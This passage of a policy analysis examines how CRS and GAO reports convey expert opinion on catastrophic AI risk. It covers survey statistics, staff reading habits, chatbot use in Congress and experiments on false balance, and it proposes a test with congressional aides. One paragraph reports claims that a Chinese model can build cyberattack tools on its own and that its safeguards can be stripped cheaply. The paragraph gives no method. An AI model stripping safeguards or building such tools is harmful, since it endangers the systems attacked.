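| What researchers think | Does "some researchers argue" fit? | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
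| 1% say 50%; the rest say zero | Yes | 0% | 1% |
| Everyone says 5% | Yes | 5% | 0% |
| The actual 2023 answers | Yes | 5% | 38% |
| 51% say 5%; 49% say 90% | Yes | 5% | 49% |
| 95% say 50%; the rest say zero | Yes | 50% | 95% |

The phrase "some researchers argue" is consistent with every row of the table, whether very few researchers are alarmed or nearly all are. The median rules out the first and last rows, but it can't distinguish a field in which everyone is mildly concerned from one in which half expect disaster. The share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10 percent does distinguish those two, but it doesn't show whether the worried researchers said 10 percent or 90.

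The average answer, 9 percent, helps clarify the 38 percent figure, because it would have been much higher if many of those respondents had said 90. Given the other figures, at most about 6 percent of respondents could have put the chance at 90 percent or more. So the survey found widespread concern, but very few people who were nearly certain of disaster.

Advocates can mislead by overstating the same data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38 percent figure in arguing that there is "a broad consensus" about the threat of catastrophe from misaligned AI. But 62 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10 percent chance, and the question wasn't specifically about misaligned AI. A member of Congress who heard "consensus" from an advocate and "some researchers" from CRS couldn't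 tell from those words that both could be describing the same survey.

### What CRS and GAO cite

None of the main CRS passages on severe risk relies on a survey of experts or on the International AI Safety Report. The 2023 survey had been public for 17 months when Harris's report on regulation came out in June 2025. CRS updated Kuiken's biosecurity briefing in November 2026, five months after the Delphi study. CRS may cite a survey elsewhere, but a reader of these two documents wouldn't learn how common concern about severe risks is among experts.

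CRS has cited Stanford's annual AI Index, so it doesn't avoid broad reviews on principle. It used the Index to describe AI's abilities, whereas the surveys in this section would help it describe expert opinion.

GAO explains its sources in more detail than CRS does, but the sources it describes for its five products on AI risk don't include a poll on catastrophe. GAO could easily collect some numbers itself. For example, its staff could have privately asked each participant at the expert meeting for its cybersecurity assessment how likely a severe attack was. The answers would have represented only the people in the room, but GAO could have given a count instead of writing "multiple experts".

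The surveys support Harris's choice to mention inaccurate output in her summary, but not her choice to leave out weapons. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the 11 scenarios. But 73 percent said the same of AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

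### Reasons to leave the numbers out

CRS and GAO have reasonable grounds to be wary of these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them were written from the perspective of people who believe in existential risk. If other skeptics declined for the same reason, the results would make the field look more worried than it is.

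Self-selection can produce extreme results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject answered 50.5 percent, on average, to a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The average among the AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2 percent.

In the 2023 survey, 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. If all of them had been skeptics like Dietterich, counting them would lower the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance from 38 to about 32 percent. The far larger group who never opened it could change the result more. If every one of them would have given less than 10 percent, the true share among the researchers contacted would be about 6 percent.

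That last assumption is very unlikely. AI Impacts found that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such advanced AI gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else, 5 percent. People with so little interest in the subject probably had some reason other than worry for taking part. Even if the share were 6 percent, about 1,000 published AI researchers would hold this view, though an analyst would then be right to call it a minority opinion.

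The other problem is that answers depend on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked one random group how likely AI was to outperform people at every task by certain years. They asked another group for the years by which the likelihood would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 34 years, and the second group's in 17. Grace and colleagues also report an experiment in which the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on the format of the question.

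Researchers raise different concerns again when surveys ask open-ended questions. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, is based on a University College London survey of this kind. The post is a weak source, and its headline doesn't contradict the other surveys, because a researcher who thinks first of false information or job losses might still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent.

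These problems make it unwise to tell Congress that the chance of extinction is 5 percent. The survey measured what researchers believed, and they have no proven record of predicting such things. But CRS already reports opinions without endorsing them when it writes "some researchers argue". That phrase doesn't solve the problem of self-selection, because the analyst still chooses which researchers to mention, and readers can't see how.

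CRS could instead use a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers how many experts or how much evidence supports each position. It could write, for example, "In a 2023 survey with a 15 percent response rate, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome; most expected AI to do more good than harm." That is short enough for a two-page briefing and includes the response rate, the effect of wording and the optimists' view, without telling Congress what to do about the risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, goes further and argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". CRS could report the experts' estimates and leave that judgment to members.

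## How members and staff use CRS and GAO reports

The wording of CRS and GAO reports can affect what Congress believes about AI only if members or their staff read it, or hear it from someone who has. The agencies' counts show how much work they do for Congress, and surveys and interviews show which sources staff say they use and trust. The best evidence would be a member citing a particular AI report and explaining how it was useful, but that is the hardest kind to find.

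### What the agencies count

The table covers fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The CRS figures are from the Library of Congress's *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). Most of the GAO figures are from *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee by the agency's acting head, Brown (2026). The total number of GAO products is from a GAO summary page (2026).

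| Activity | CRS | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Direct help to offices | More than 76,000 requests | More than 640 instances of technical assistance |
| Products | More than 1,100 new and 1,900 updated | 671 |
| Events | 308 seminars, with more than 11,800 participants | 14 events in about the same period, plus weekly information sessions |
| Hearings | No figure | 46 requests to testify; citations in more than 185 other hearings |

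Congressional offices use CRS heavily. It received about 140 requests for every member of Congress, though some came from committees. But the totals cover every subject, and neither CRS nor GAO says how many of the requests or briefings concerned AI.

Many of the requests probably had little to do with legislation. Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that one of its most popular reports is a list of government contacts staff can use to help constituents. Kevin Kosar, the former CRS analyst, complained in 2015 that an agency designed for policy analysis was spending a lot of its time on constituent requests. An office could call CRS every week about matters like veterans' benefits without ever asking about AI.

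In the Library's funding request to Congress, the chapter on CRS mentions AI only as a tool for CRS's own work, such as summarizing public comments on regulations. The chapter lists health insurance, cryptocurrency and energy development among the subjects on which CRS plans to help Congress in 2026. These are only examples, but the request does not present advice on AI policy as one of CRS's main services.

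GAO can say more about its influence because much of its work is public. Members and witnesses cited GAO in more than 185 hearings at which it didn't testify. A citation is good evidence that someone found a GAO report useful, but much weaker evidence that the report changed anyone's mind, because a member who already wants to cut a program may cite GAO only for support.

GAO can sometimes trace a law to its advice. It recommended that Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury, to stop payments to dead people. Congress allowed this for three years. The Treasury reported $109 million in payment errors identified, prevented or recovered in the first year, and Congress then made the arrangement permanent. The other laws that Brown credits partly to GAO concern matters such as Medicaid, air traffic control and food for the armed forces, and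 none concerns AI.

That may be partly because GAO writes about AI in technology assessments, which offer policy options instead of recommendations. Eight of the 44 assessments it has published or begun since 2019 have AI in their titles. If Congress passed a law limiting what AI can do without human approval, GAO could point out that it had listed this option in November 2026. But it would have trouble showing that the option had led to the law, particularly since it had listed other options too.

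CRS's influence is even harder to show because the agency keeps offices' requests confidential. A member can use an argument from a private CRS memorandum in a speech without saying where it came from. CRS may therefore influence AI policy much more than the public record suggests, or it may have very little influence.

### What staff say about CRS and GAO

Congressional staff seem to trust both agencies. In 2019 the Public Affairs Council, an association for lobbyists and other public affairs staff, published *Surround Sound*, an online survey of 173 congressional and federal employees. According to The Social Media Monthly's *Congressional Staff Love To Tweet, But Wary Of Social Media*, 90 percent of respondents trusted GAO for policy information and 88 percent trusted CRS.

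But respondents also trusted almost every other source. Of those surveyed, 86 percent trusted federal agencies, about 80 percent trusted trade associations and 79 percent trusted think tanks. About 16 more of the 173 respondents trusted CRS than trusted think tanks. Since the survey mixed congressional staff with employees of federal agencies, the figures for Congress alone could be higher or lower. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covered policy information in general.

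CRS's vague wording could matter more because aides who trust CRS have less reason to check its claims. An aide will check a claim that "some researchers" are worried about AI if it comes from a lobbyist the aide suspects of exaggerating.

Staff often don't have time to check anyway. In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan group that tries to make Congress work better, surveyed 184 senior staff. Good Authority's *Congress just doesn't know enough to do its job well. Here's why* concluded from the results that Congress had a "huge knowledge gap". Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis* reported that only 6 percent of respondents were very satisfied that members had the time and resources to understand policy, though others may have been somewhat satisfied.

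The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, based on surveys of nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019, describes them as overworked, underpaid and short of policy experience because so many leave. Such an aide is likely to read only the summary of a long report. Laurie Harris left weapons out of the summary of her 2025 report on AI regulation, so an aide who read only that would come away with a milder idea of the risks than one who read the full report.

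The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* suggests that staff access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch may have improved since then, based on a comparison of surveys from 2022 and late 2023. But the foundation invited more than 2,700 senior staff to take the later survey, and only 138, or about 5 percent, completed it. About three-quarters of the respondents were chiefs of staff or held similarly senior jobs, so the survey provides little evidence about junior aides, who may do much of the reading.

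*Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (2019) uses an April 2013 survey of more than 150 Washington-area policy analysts at universities, think tanks, research organizations and government agencies. These analysts can describe how analysis reaches Congress, but they may not know whether anyone reads it, and they have an interest in believing that someone does.

Little research has examined the people who read these reports. Penn State's *New survey measures the role of science in U.S. Congress* (2021) describes a 68-item survey of 80 congressional staff about their use of research, their contact with researchers and their sources of information. According to the announcement, it may have been the first attempt to quantify the use of research in Congress. The sample was small for an institution with thousands of staff.

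### What interviews add

These samples are small partly because offices discourage staff from answering surveys, according to the newsletter First Branch Forecast. Its team has interviewed staff in depth for a project to build a tool for evaluating bills, but doesn't say how many people it interviewed. Its account is therefore best read as the opinion of experienced observers.

In their view, how aides use a report depends on their experience, where they work, how soon they need an answer and what they need it for. Some aides want objective research, while others want to confirm an opinion or prepare a public statement. Aides in the second group could use a balanced CRS report on AI to support either side of the debate over regulation, by quoting only the proponents or only the opponents.

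First Branch Forecast also writes that staff don't usually start their search on CRS's website and don't have time to visit GAO's site and several others afterward. CRS reported nearly a million hits on its site in fiscal year 2024, but hits don't measure how many people visited or how much they read. Some CRS reports are easier to find on the open web than on the site CRS runs for Congress.

Staff can also call an analyst. CRS held about 1,850 in-person consultations in fiscal year 2024. At the June 2026 hearing, Donfried said that when an office wants a memorandum with full citations but has very little time, CRS may call the aide, ask what the member urgently needs to know, and provide only that. On AI risk, such a short answer could omit a qualification that the memorandum would have included.

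Britain has studied how legislators use research somewhat better than the United States has. In 2017 its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology published a study of the role of research in Parliament that drew on a survey of 157 people. First Branch Forecast suggests that CRS could do the same. CRS could also test its wording directly by asking staff who had read one of its AI briefings what they thought most experts believed.

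### Chatbots

CRS and GAO now also compete with AI as a source of information. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consulting firm Penta Group, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). About as many said the same of experts and of web searches.

The sample included officials in the administration and federal agencies, so it doesn't give a figure for Congress alone. It's also unclear what "informs" means, since it could cover both asking a chatbot whether AI is dangerous and asking it to shorten a GAO report. But the one-year rise is large enough to suggest a real change.

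Congress shows signs of the same change. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that one of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendment summaries contained the phrase "Claude responded", and that she afterwards said "most staff" use AI. At the June hearing, Representative Greg Murphy asked a chatbot whether AI should replace CRS, and it answered "probably not". One House office has built its own AI tool for bill summaries and floor strategy, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

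Donfried advised members to "go to CRS first" because she wasn't confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis. CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards. The tests took two years, so some of the models were probably out of date by the time she testified. The tests also covered bill summaries, which CRS writes in a particular format, rather than explanations of a subject like AI risk.

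CRS reports may reach some readers through chatbots. In fiscal year 2025, CRS began publishing its reports in a format that software can read easily and making them available to other programs through Congress.gov. A chatbot that draws on a CRS briefing could shorten "some researchers argue" to "researchers argue", which would make the concern sound more common. It could also add survey results that CRS left out. An aide reading the chatbot's answer might not see the original wording or know that it came from CRS.

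Several lawmakers at the hearing worried about whether chatbots are accurate or politically neutral. An aide who asks ChatGPT or Claude about the dangers of AI faces a further problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic make those chatbots. Someone who discounts the companies' public warnings as self-interested should be at least as careful with their chatbots.

### Where members get their warnings about AI

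Nobody appears to have published a count of how Congress cites CRS and GAO reports on AI. A researcher could make one by searching committee reports, hearing transcripts, bills, letters and floor speeches for the reports' titles, and recording whether each citation was for a definition, a legal fact, a risk or a policy option. The House AI task force's December 2024 report would be a good place to start. The count would miss aides who read a report but didn't cite it.

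Members' statements about severe risk suggest that scientists, companies and advocates have reached them directly. Roll Call's June 2024 article *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* covers several members who were worried. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree and co-chaired the House task force, had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so he did not need CRS to tell him about that risk.

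Lieu was less sure about the details. When asked about AI that could give instructions for a better chemical or biological weapon, he said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data". A CRS or GAO report could have helped here, since the members already knew that some experts were worried and needed to know how good the evidence was. GAO's report on how companies train and protect their models came out four months later, but it would have been little help on that question.

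In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In the article, Romney says he wants to restrict AI uses that could have "existential" consequences, but doesn't name a source for his concern. The article doesn't mention CRS or GAO, but this is weak evidence that the senators hadn't used either agency's work, because a reporter has little reason to ask what an aide read before drafting a proposal.

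The Senate's own summary of expert opinion, like CRS's, was vague about how many experts were worried. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, led months of briefings with technology executives, civil society groups and experts. The resulting road map and related material mentioned existential risk only once. They noted that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm, while others were more optimistic. Schumer's group had heard these people in person and could have counted them. So even if CRS reported more precisely how many experts are worried, members would still get vague accounts from other sources, including their own leaders.

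Companies and advocates have been much more specific. An IBM executive told participants at one of Schumer's briefings that she didn't think AI was an existential risk. Up to 100 IBM executives later went to Washington to discuss AI legislation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that waiting for concrete harms before regulating frontier models would almost certainly mean acting too late. Congressional offices could also read a 2024 report on catastrophic AI risk that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department.

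Members also hear from outside experts at hearings. The U.S. House of Representatives' witness list for one hearing in the 2025–2026 Congress includes the head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, two company founders, a researcher from the R Street Institute and the Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier. Such witnesses can recommend what Congress should do, which CRS analysts avoid doing.

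By 2026 AI developers were an important source of warnings. *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026), which appeared two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of frontier models, is about lawmakers who wanted guardrails on AI before the midterm elections. The Dr. Frankenstein of the title is presumably an AI developer. The comparison is unfair to developers who have warned about the risks for years, but it explains why a member might take their warnings seriously, since they are talking about their own products.

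A November 2026 House report on Chinese AI models also relied on a developer's findings. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months investigating why American companies use these models. They got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and met privately with agencies, industry and academics. The chairmen don't mention CRS or GAO when describing this work, though the "public and government research" they say they reviewed could include work by either.

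The chairmen report that an American developer had found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Its abilities were comparable to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. They add that anyone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and that NIST considered it the most capable freely downloadable model for cyber operations. CRS had described Mythos mainly as part of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. The chairmen used Mythos to show how quickly a dangerous ability had spread, and they told their colleagues directly that this was a threat, without attributing the opinion to "some researchers".

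## What experiments show about balanced and hedged accounts of expert opinion

Psychologists have found that a balanced account of a dispute changes what readers think experts believe when most experts are on one side, but much less when experts are divided. None of the experiments described here used text about AI, and few of the participants worked in politics, so applying the results to CRS and GAO requires several further assumptions.

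The concern about what critics call false balance, which means giving two positions equal room when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly divided, comes from journalism. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of how leading American newspapers had covered climate change, and argued that the habit of giving both sides had biased the coverage. They studied what newspapers printed, and it takes an experiment to show what readers concluded from it.

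### Balanced articles on vaccines

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly gave 327 people one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims against it, one only claims for it, and one covered an unrelated topic. Scientists have thoroughly discredited the link, but people who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012) describes an experiment with 320 undergraduates and much the same four kinds of article.

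These experiments are close to real news reading, but the balanced article contained claims that the one-sided article didn't, so readers may have reacted to those claims and not to the balance. Readers also had no other information about how many experts were on each side. Someone who has read only one expert for and one against can reasonably conclude that experts disagree.

Other early results were mixed. Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee found in 2004 that adding a comment from a dissenting expert to a newspaper article had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, though adding studies with opposite results did. In a 2012 experiment by Jakob Jensen and Ryan Hurley, conflicting articles made one scientific issue seem more uncertain and another seem less uncertain.

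### Balance alongside exact numbers

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) dealt with the weakness by telling every reader how many experts were on each side. In one study, 402 Americans recruited online each read about one of four economic claims that a panel of leading economists had rated. The economists largely agreed on two of the claims. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy, and 2 percent disagreed. They were split on the other two. For example, 38 percent agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

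Some participants saw only the percentages, while the others also saw short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. Everyone then rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen economists would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 more economists would accept the claim.

On the combined measure, people who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between claims that economists agreed on and claims that divided them. This was mostly because the comments made agreement on the first kind of claim look weaker than it was. The comments changed little for the claims that divided economists.

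Reading the comments had a modest effect. It accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in answers that remained after Koehler allowed for the other factors, and it wasn't statistically reliable for the prediction about 20 more economists on its own. But people who had read the comments were also less inclined to say that economists agreed enough on the carbon tax and similar claims to guide government policy.

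The order of the comments may matter too. On a five-point scale of whether there was enough agreement to guide policy, the average rating was 3.25 when the supporting comment came first and 2.87 when the opposing comment did. Harris puts the proponents of AI regulation before the opponents in her 2025 report, which could give the proponents a small, unintended advantage. This evidence may be weak, because order had no reliable effect on any of the other measures, and one positive result among several tests can be due to chance.

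Koehler found a similar pattern with film reviews. In three studies, about 800 people estimated the overall scores of ten films from the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less clearly between the acclaimed films and the mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the third study, people who had read the excerpts estimated the acclaimed films' scores at 84 out of 100 on average, while those who had seen only the counts estimated 89.

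The effect was largest in that study, where Koehler had asked people to rate each excerpt before they judged the film. This suggests that balance distorts readers' judgments more when they concentrate on the quotations. He proposes several explanations, including that two opposing comments lead readers to picture two camps and shift their estimates toward an even split. He didn't test the explanations against each other.

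### Whether a weight-of-evidence statement repairs the damage

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that a contrarian's view lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement. According to Northwestern University's account of the work, *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022), emphasizing the consensus made people give less weight to those who deny climate change.

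Such statements help, but Koehler's results suggest that a balanced pair of quotations still affects readers who have the exact percentages in front of them. He also cites a 2015 study in which a vaguer note that one expert held a minority view only partly corrected the effect. In another study he cites, figures worked better alongside a photograph of the scientists in the majority, though CRS is unlikely to use such photographs. If CRS added a survey result to a briefing that still quoted one expert on each side, readers might remember the quotations and give the number too little weight.

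Telling people what experts believe also changes their own beliefs less than it changes their view of expert opinion. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, a single statement of the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs by only about 0.12. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* describes one study in which messages about the consensus didn't increase support for climate policy and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans, and another in which they didn't change beliefs about climate change.

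This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better wording would change votes on AI. It may reassure CRS, which makes no recommendations and would have more reason to worry if reporting expert opinion accurately pushed members strongly toward one policy.

### How readers interpret words for probability

A report can also mislead about how likely experts think an event is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, tried to prevent this by assigning a probability range to each of seven phrases. "Very likely", for example, means a chance of more than 90 percent.

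Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, and another could consult the panel's table of what its probability phrases mean. Two more groups saw a range of numbers beside each phrase, either the panel's own range or a narrower one. The table below pools the two groups that saw no numbers in the text and, separately, the two that did.

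| Phrase | What the panel meant | Median estimate without numbers in the text | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, especially for "very unlikely". A quarter of all participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Even with the numerical meaning printed next to each phrase, 41 percent of estimates fell outside the panel's ranges, compared with 53 percent without it. Some of the sentences were awkward (in one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent), but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

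*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later, much larger study that confirmed the pattern, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's uncertainty phrases as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27 percent interpreted the phrases as the panel did, rising to 40 percent when they also saw numbers.

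The panel is partly to blame because, Budescu argues, its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower than what people ordinarily mean by those phrases. When he and his colleagues redrew the ranges to match everyday use, about 40 percent of British and Australian readers' estimates fell within them, compared with 26 percent for the panel's ranges.

CRS has no such table. Its usual hedges, "may" and "could", mean only that something is possible, and these experiments didn't test them. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that cautious language always makes a danger seem smaller. If CRS wrote that experts considered human extinction from AI "very unlikely", meaning about 5 percent, some readers would probably imagine a chance closer to one in three.

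### Experiments on politicians

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Politicians handle evidence for a living, and might do it better.

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39 percent of the country's total. In one experiment, councillors saw invented figures for two schools. At the first, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 dissatisfied. At the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84 percent satisfied against 77 percent, but councillors had to compare proportions to see this. A parallel experiment used figures on road maintenance.

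When the suppliers had neutral names such as "School A", about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, whatever they thought of private services. When the labels were "public" and "private", councillors whose views the figures confirmed were right 84 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 38 to 61 percent for those whose views the figures contradicted most. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a bias of similar size.

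Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias but reported that it made the bias worse. That finding is weak because it depends on one statistically significant result out of four comparisons among the politicians, and the citizens showed nothing similar. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that politicians also resist attempts to correct such biases more than the public does.

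Members of Congress may therefore still misread an exact number in a CRS briefing. But the Danish experiments concerned outsourcing, which left and right have long disagreed about. Republicans and Democrats have sponsored bills on severe AI risk together, so members may have weaker partisan loyalties on AI, and if so the bias should be smaller.

Legislators can also learn from neutral staff. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment in an American state legislature. Zelizer, then an intern for its veterans caucus, gave 76 legislators private briefings on four bills each, chosen at random from 16. He explained the problem, the cost and what the bill would change. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others.

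The briefings could also reduce support for a bill. Zelizer told about 19 legislators that one bill had a drafting error, and they were 16 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. These estimates are rough because so few legislators were briefed on the bill. Across the bills, Zelizer also found that information increased polarization, because it persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to.

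Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, also tested whether the source of information matters. A caucus staffer and a citizen lobbyist gave the same information to different legislators, chosen at random from 81. Support was 26.7 percent after the staffer's briefings, 13.5 percent after the lobbyist's and 16.3 percent with neither. Much of the staffer's apparent advantage arose because he happened to get more popular bills, and adjusting for that reduced it to about 4 points over the control group. In three further experiments, lobbyists' messages to about 200 legislators at a time had no measurable effect.

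CRS and GAO resemble the staffer more than the lobbyist, so their reports could plausibly affect what members do. But the researchers studied conversations about veterans' benefits, with a person who could answer questions. They measured support for bills and didn't ask legislators what experts believed.

### From the experiments to CRS and GAO

The first difficulty in applying these experiments to Congress is that the participants may read differently from congressional staff. People paid 25 cents for a short online task have little reason to read closely, while a committee aide may know the subject and have a hearing to prepare for. But many aides are inexperienced and rushed, and the Danish councillors did no better than ordinary citizens, so working in Congress may not protect anyone from these errors.

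The second is that experts agree vaccines don't cause autism, but the 2023 survey of AI researchers found no such consensus on the chance of an extremely bad outcome. An account with two camps describes the survey's results fairly well. Koehler's results on the minimum wage also suggest that balanced accounts do little harm when experts are really divided.

Experts agree more on some narrower points. Most respondents to the same survey, for example, took seriously the danger that AI could help people make engineered viruses. If an analyst gave doubts about this danger equal prominence, readers could underestimate how widely researchers share the concern. Whether CRS's style is falsely balanced therefore has to be checked for each claim rather than judged in general.

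It also applies only to facts and expert opinion. Harris's arguments for and against new regulation and GAO's lists of policy options concern what Congress should do, and these experiments give no reason to present those choices less evenly.

The third difficulty is that the text in the experiments differs in form from CRS's usual wording. The experimenters put two opposing views side by side, as CRS does when it sets Anthropic's account of a cyberattack against the doubts of "some researchers". More often, CRS attributes a worry to "some researchers" without saying how many there are, and none of these experiments tested that phrase. Readers might differ on whether "some" means a handful or a group as large as its opponents.

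A balanced passage could therefore make a view seem either more or less common among experts than it is. Suppose the passage pulls every reader's guess toward the middle. To use invented numbers, a reader might guess that 30 in 100 experts hold a view when only 5 do, or that 60 hold it when 90 do. So a critic can't assume that CRS's caution always plays down the danger.

The same passage could even lead readers to underestimate how many experts take extinction seriously and overestimate how likely those experts think it is. The word "some" might suggest only a few experts, and "could" doesn't indicate that many of them mean 5 or 10 percent.

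### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test how balanced and hedged accounts of expert opinion affect readers by giving congressional staff different versions of one In Focus briefing. Every version would be true, and only the passage on severe risk would change.

| Version | Passage on severe risk |
|---|---|
| No passage | Nothing on severe risk |
| Attributed claim | "Some researchers argue that advanced AI could lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction." |
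| Balanced | The same sentence, then "Other researchers consider this very unlikely." |
| Numbers | "In a 2023 survey that 15 percent of those contacted answered, 38 percent of AI researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 42 percent gave it less than 5 percent." |
| Balanced with numbers | The balanced passage followed by the numbers |

A computer would randomly assign each aide a version. The aides would then guess how many out of every 100 researchers in the survey had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The right answer is 38. The question is limited to the survey because nobody knows what all experts think.

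Aides who had just read the number could repeat it from memory, so the researchers should also ask Koehler's question about two experts picked at random, and ask all the questions again two weeks later. They should look at the individual guesses as well as the average, because if half the aides said 5 and half said 71, the average would be right even though every aide was wrong.

A second passage should cover a point on which researchers agree more, such as the danger of engineered viruses. If balance did more harm in that passage than in the one on extinction, Koehler's main result would hold for AI.

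The aides should also rate how neutral and trustworthy the briefing seemed, which would test whether CRS's old fear of appearing to take sides is justified. If the numbers made guesses more accurate but led many Republicans or many Democrats to trust CRS less, its managers would have reason to hesitate before including them.

Recruiting enough staff would be the hardest part. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, as in Koehler's second film study, researchers would need about 130 aides per version, or roughly 640 for all five. The Congressional Management Foundation's latest survey of senior staff drew far fewer responses than that. A first trial could compare only the attributed claim and the numbers, which would require about 260 aides.

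CRS is better placed to recruit them than an outside group, and it could include a short exercise in one of its seminars on AI. Zelizer's experience is encouraging, since every legislator he approached agreed to meet him. He had the approval of party leaders and was offering something useful.

If aides who read "some researchers argue" guessed the share of concerned researchers about as accurately as those who read the numbers, CRS would have little reason to change its wording. If most of them guessed 10 percent, the phrase would be leading them to underestimate a widespread concern, and if most guessed 80 percent, to overestimate it. Guesses scattered from 5 to 95 percent would be just as informative, because they would mean that the briefing had left the question open and aides were supplying their own answers.

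## What happened when legislative analysts reached unwelcome conclusions

CRS's managers might hesitate to print survey numbers even if an experiment showed that they gave congressional staff a better idea of expert opinion. Analysts have got into trouble before for writing or speaking plainly. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 after years of complaints about bias. CRS moved a senior specialist out of his job in 2006 after he spoke to a reporter, and in 2012 it withdrew a paper on tax rates that Republican senators disliked.

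None of these cases concerned AI. They make it plausible that an analyst would hedge to avoid trouble, but they can't show why any particular sentence about AI was hedged, because the analyst may have thought the evidence was weak. Reporters also rarely cover an unwelcome conclusion that members accept quietly, so the disputes that became public probably make plain writing look riskier than it is.

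### The Office of Technology Assessment

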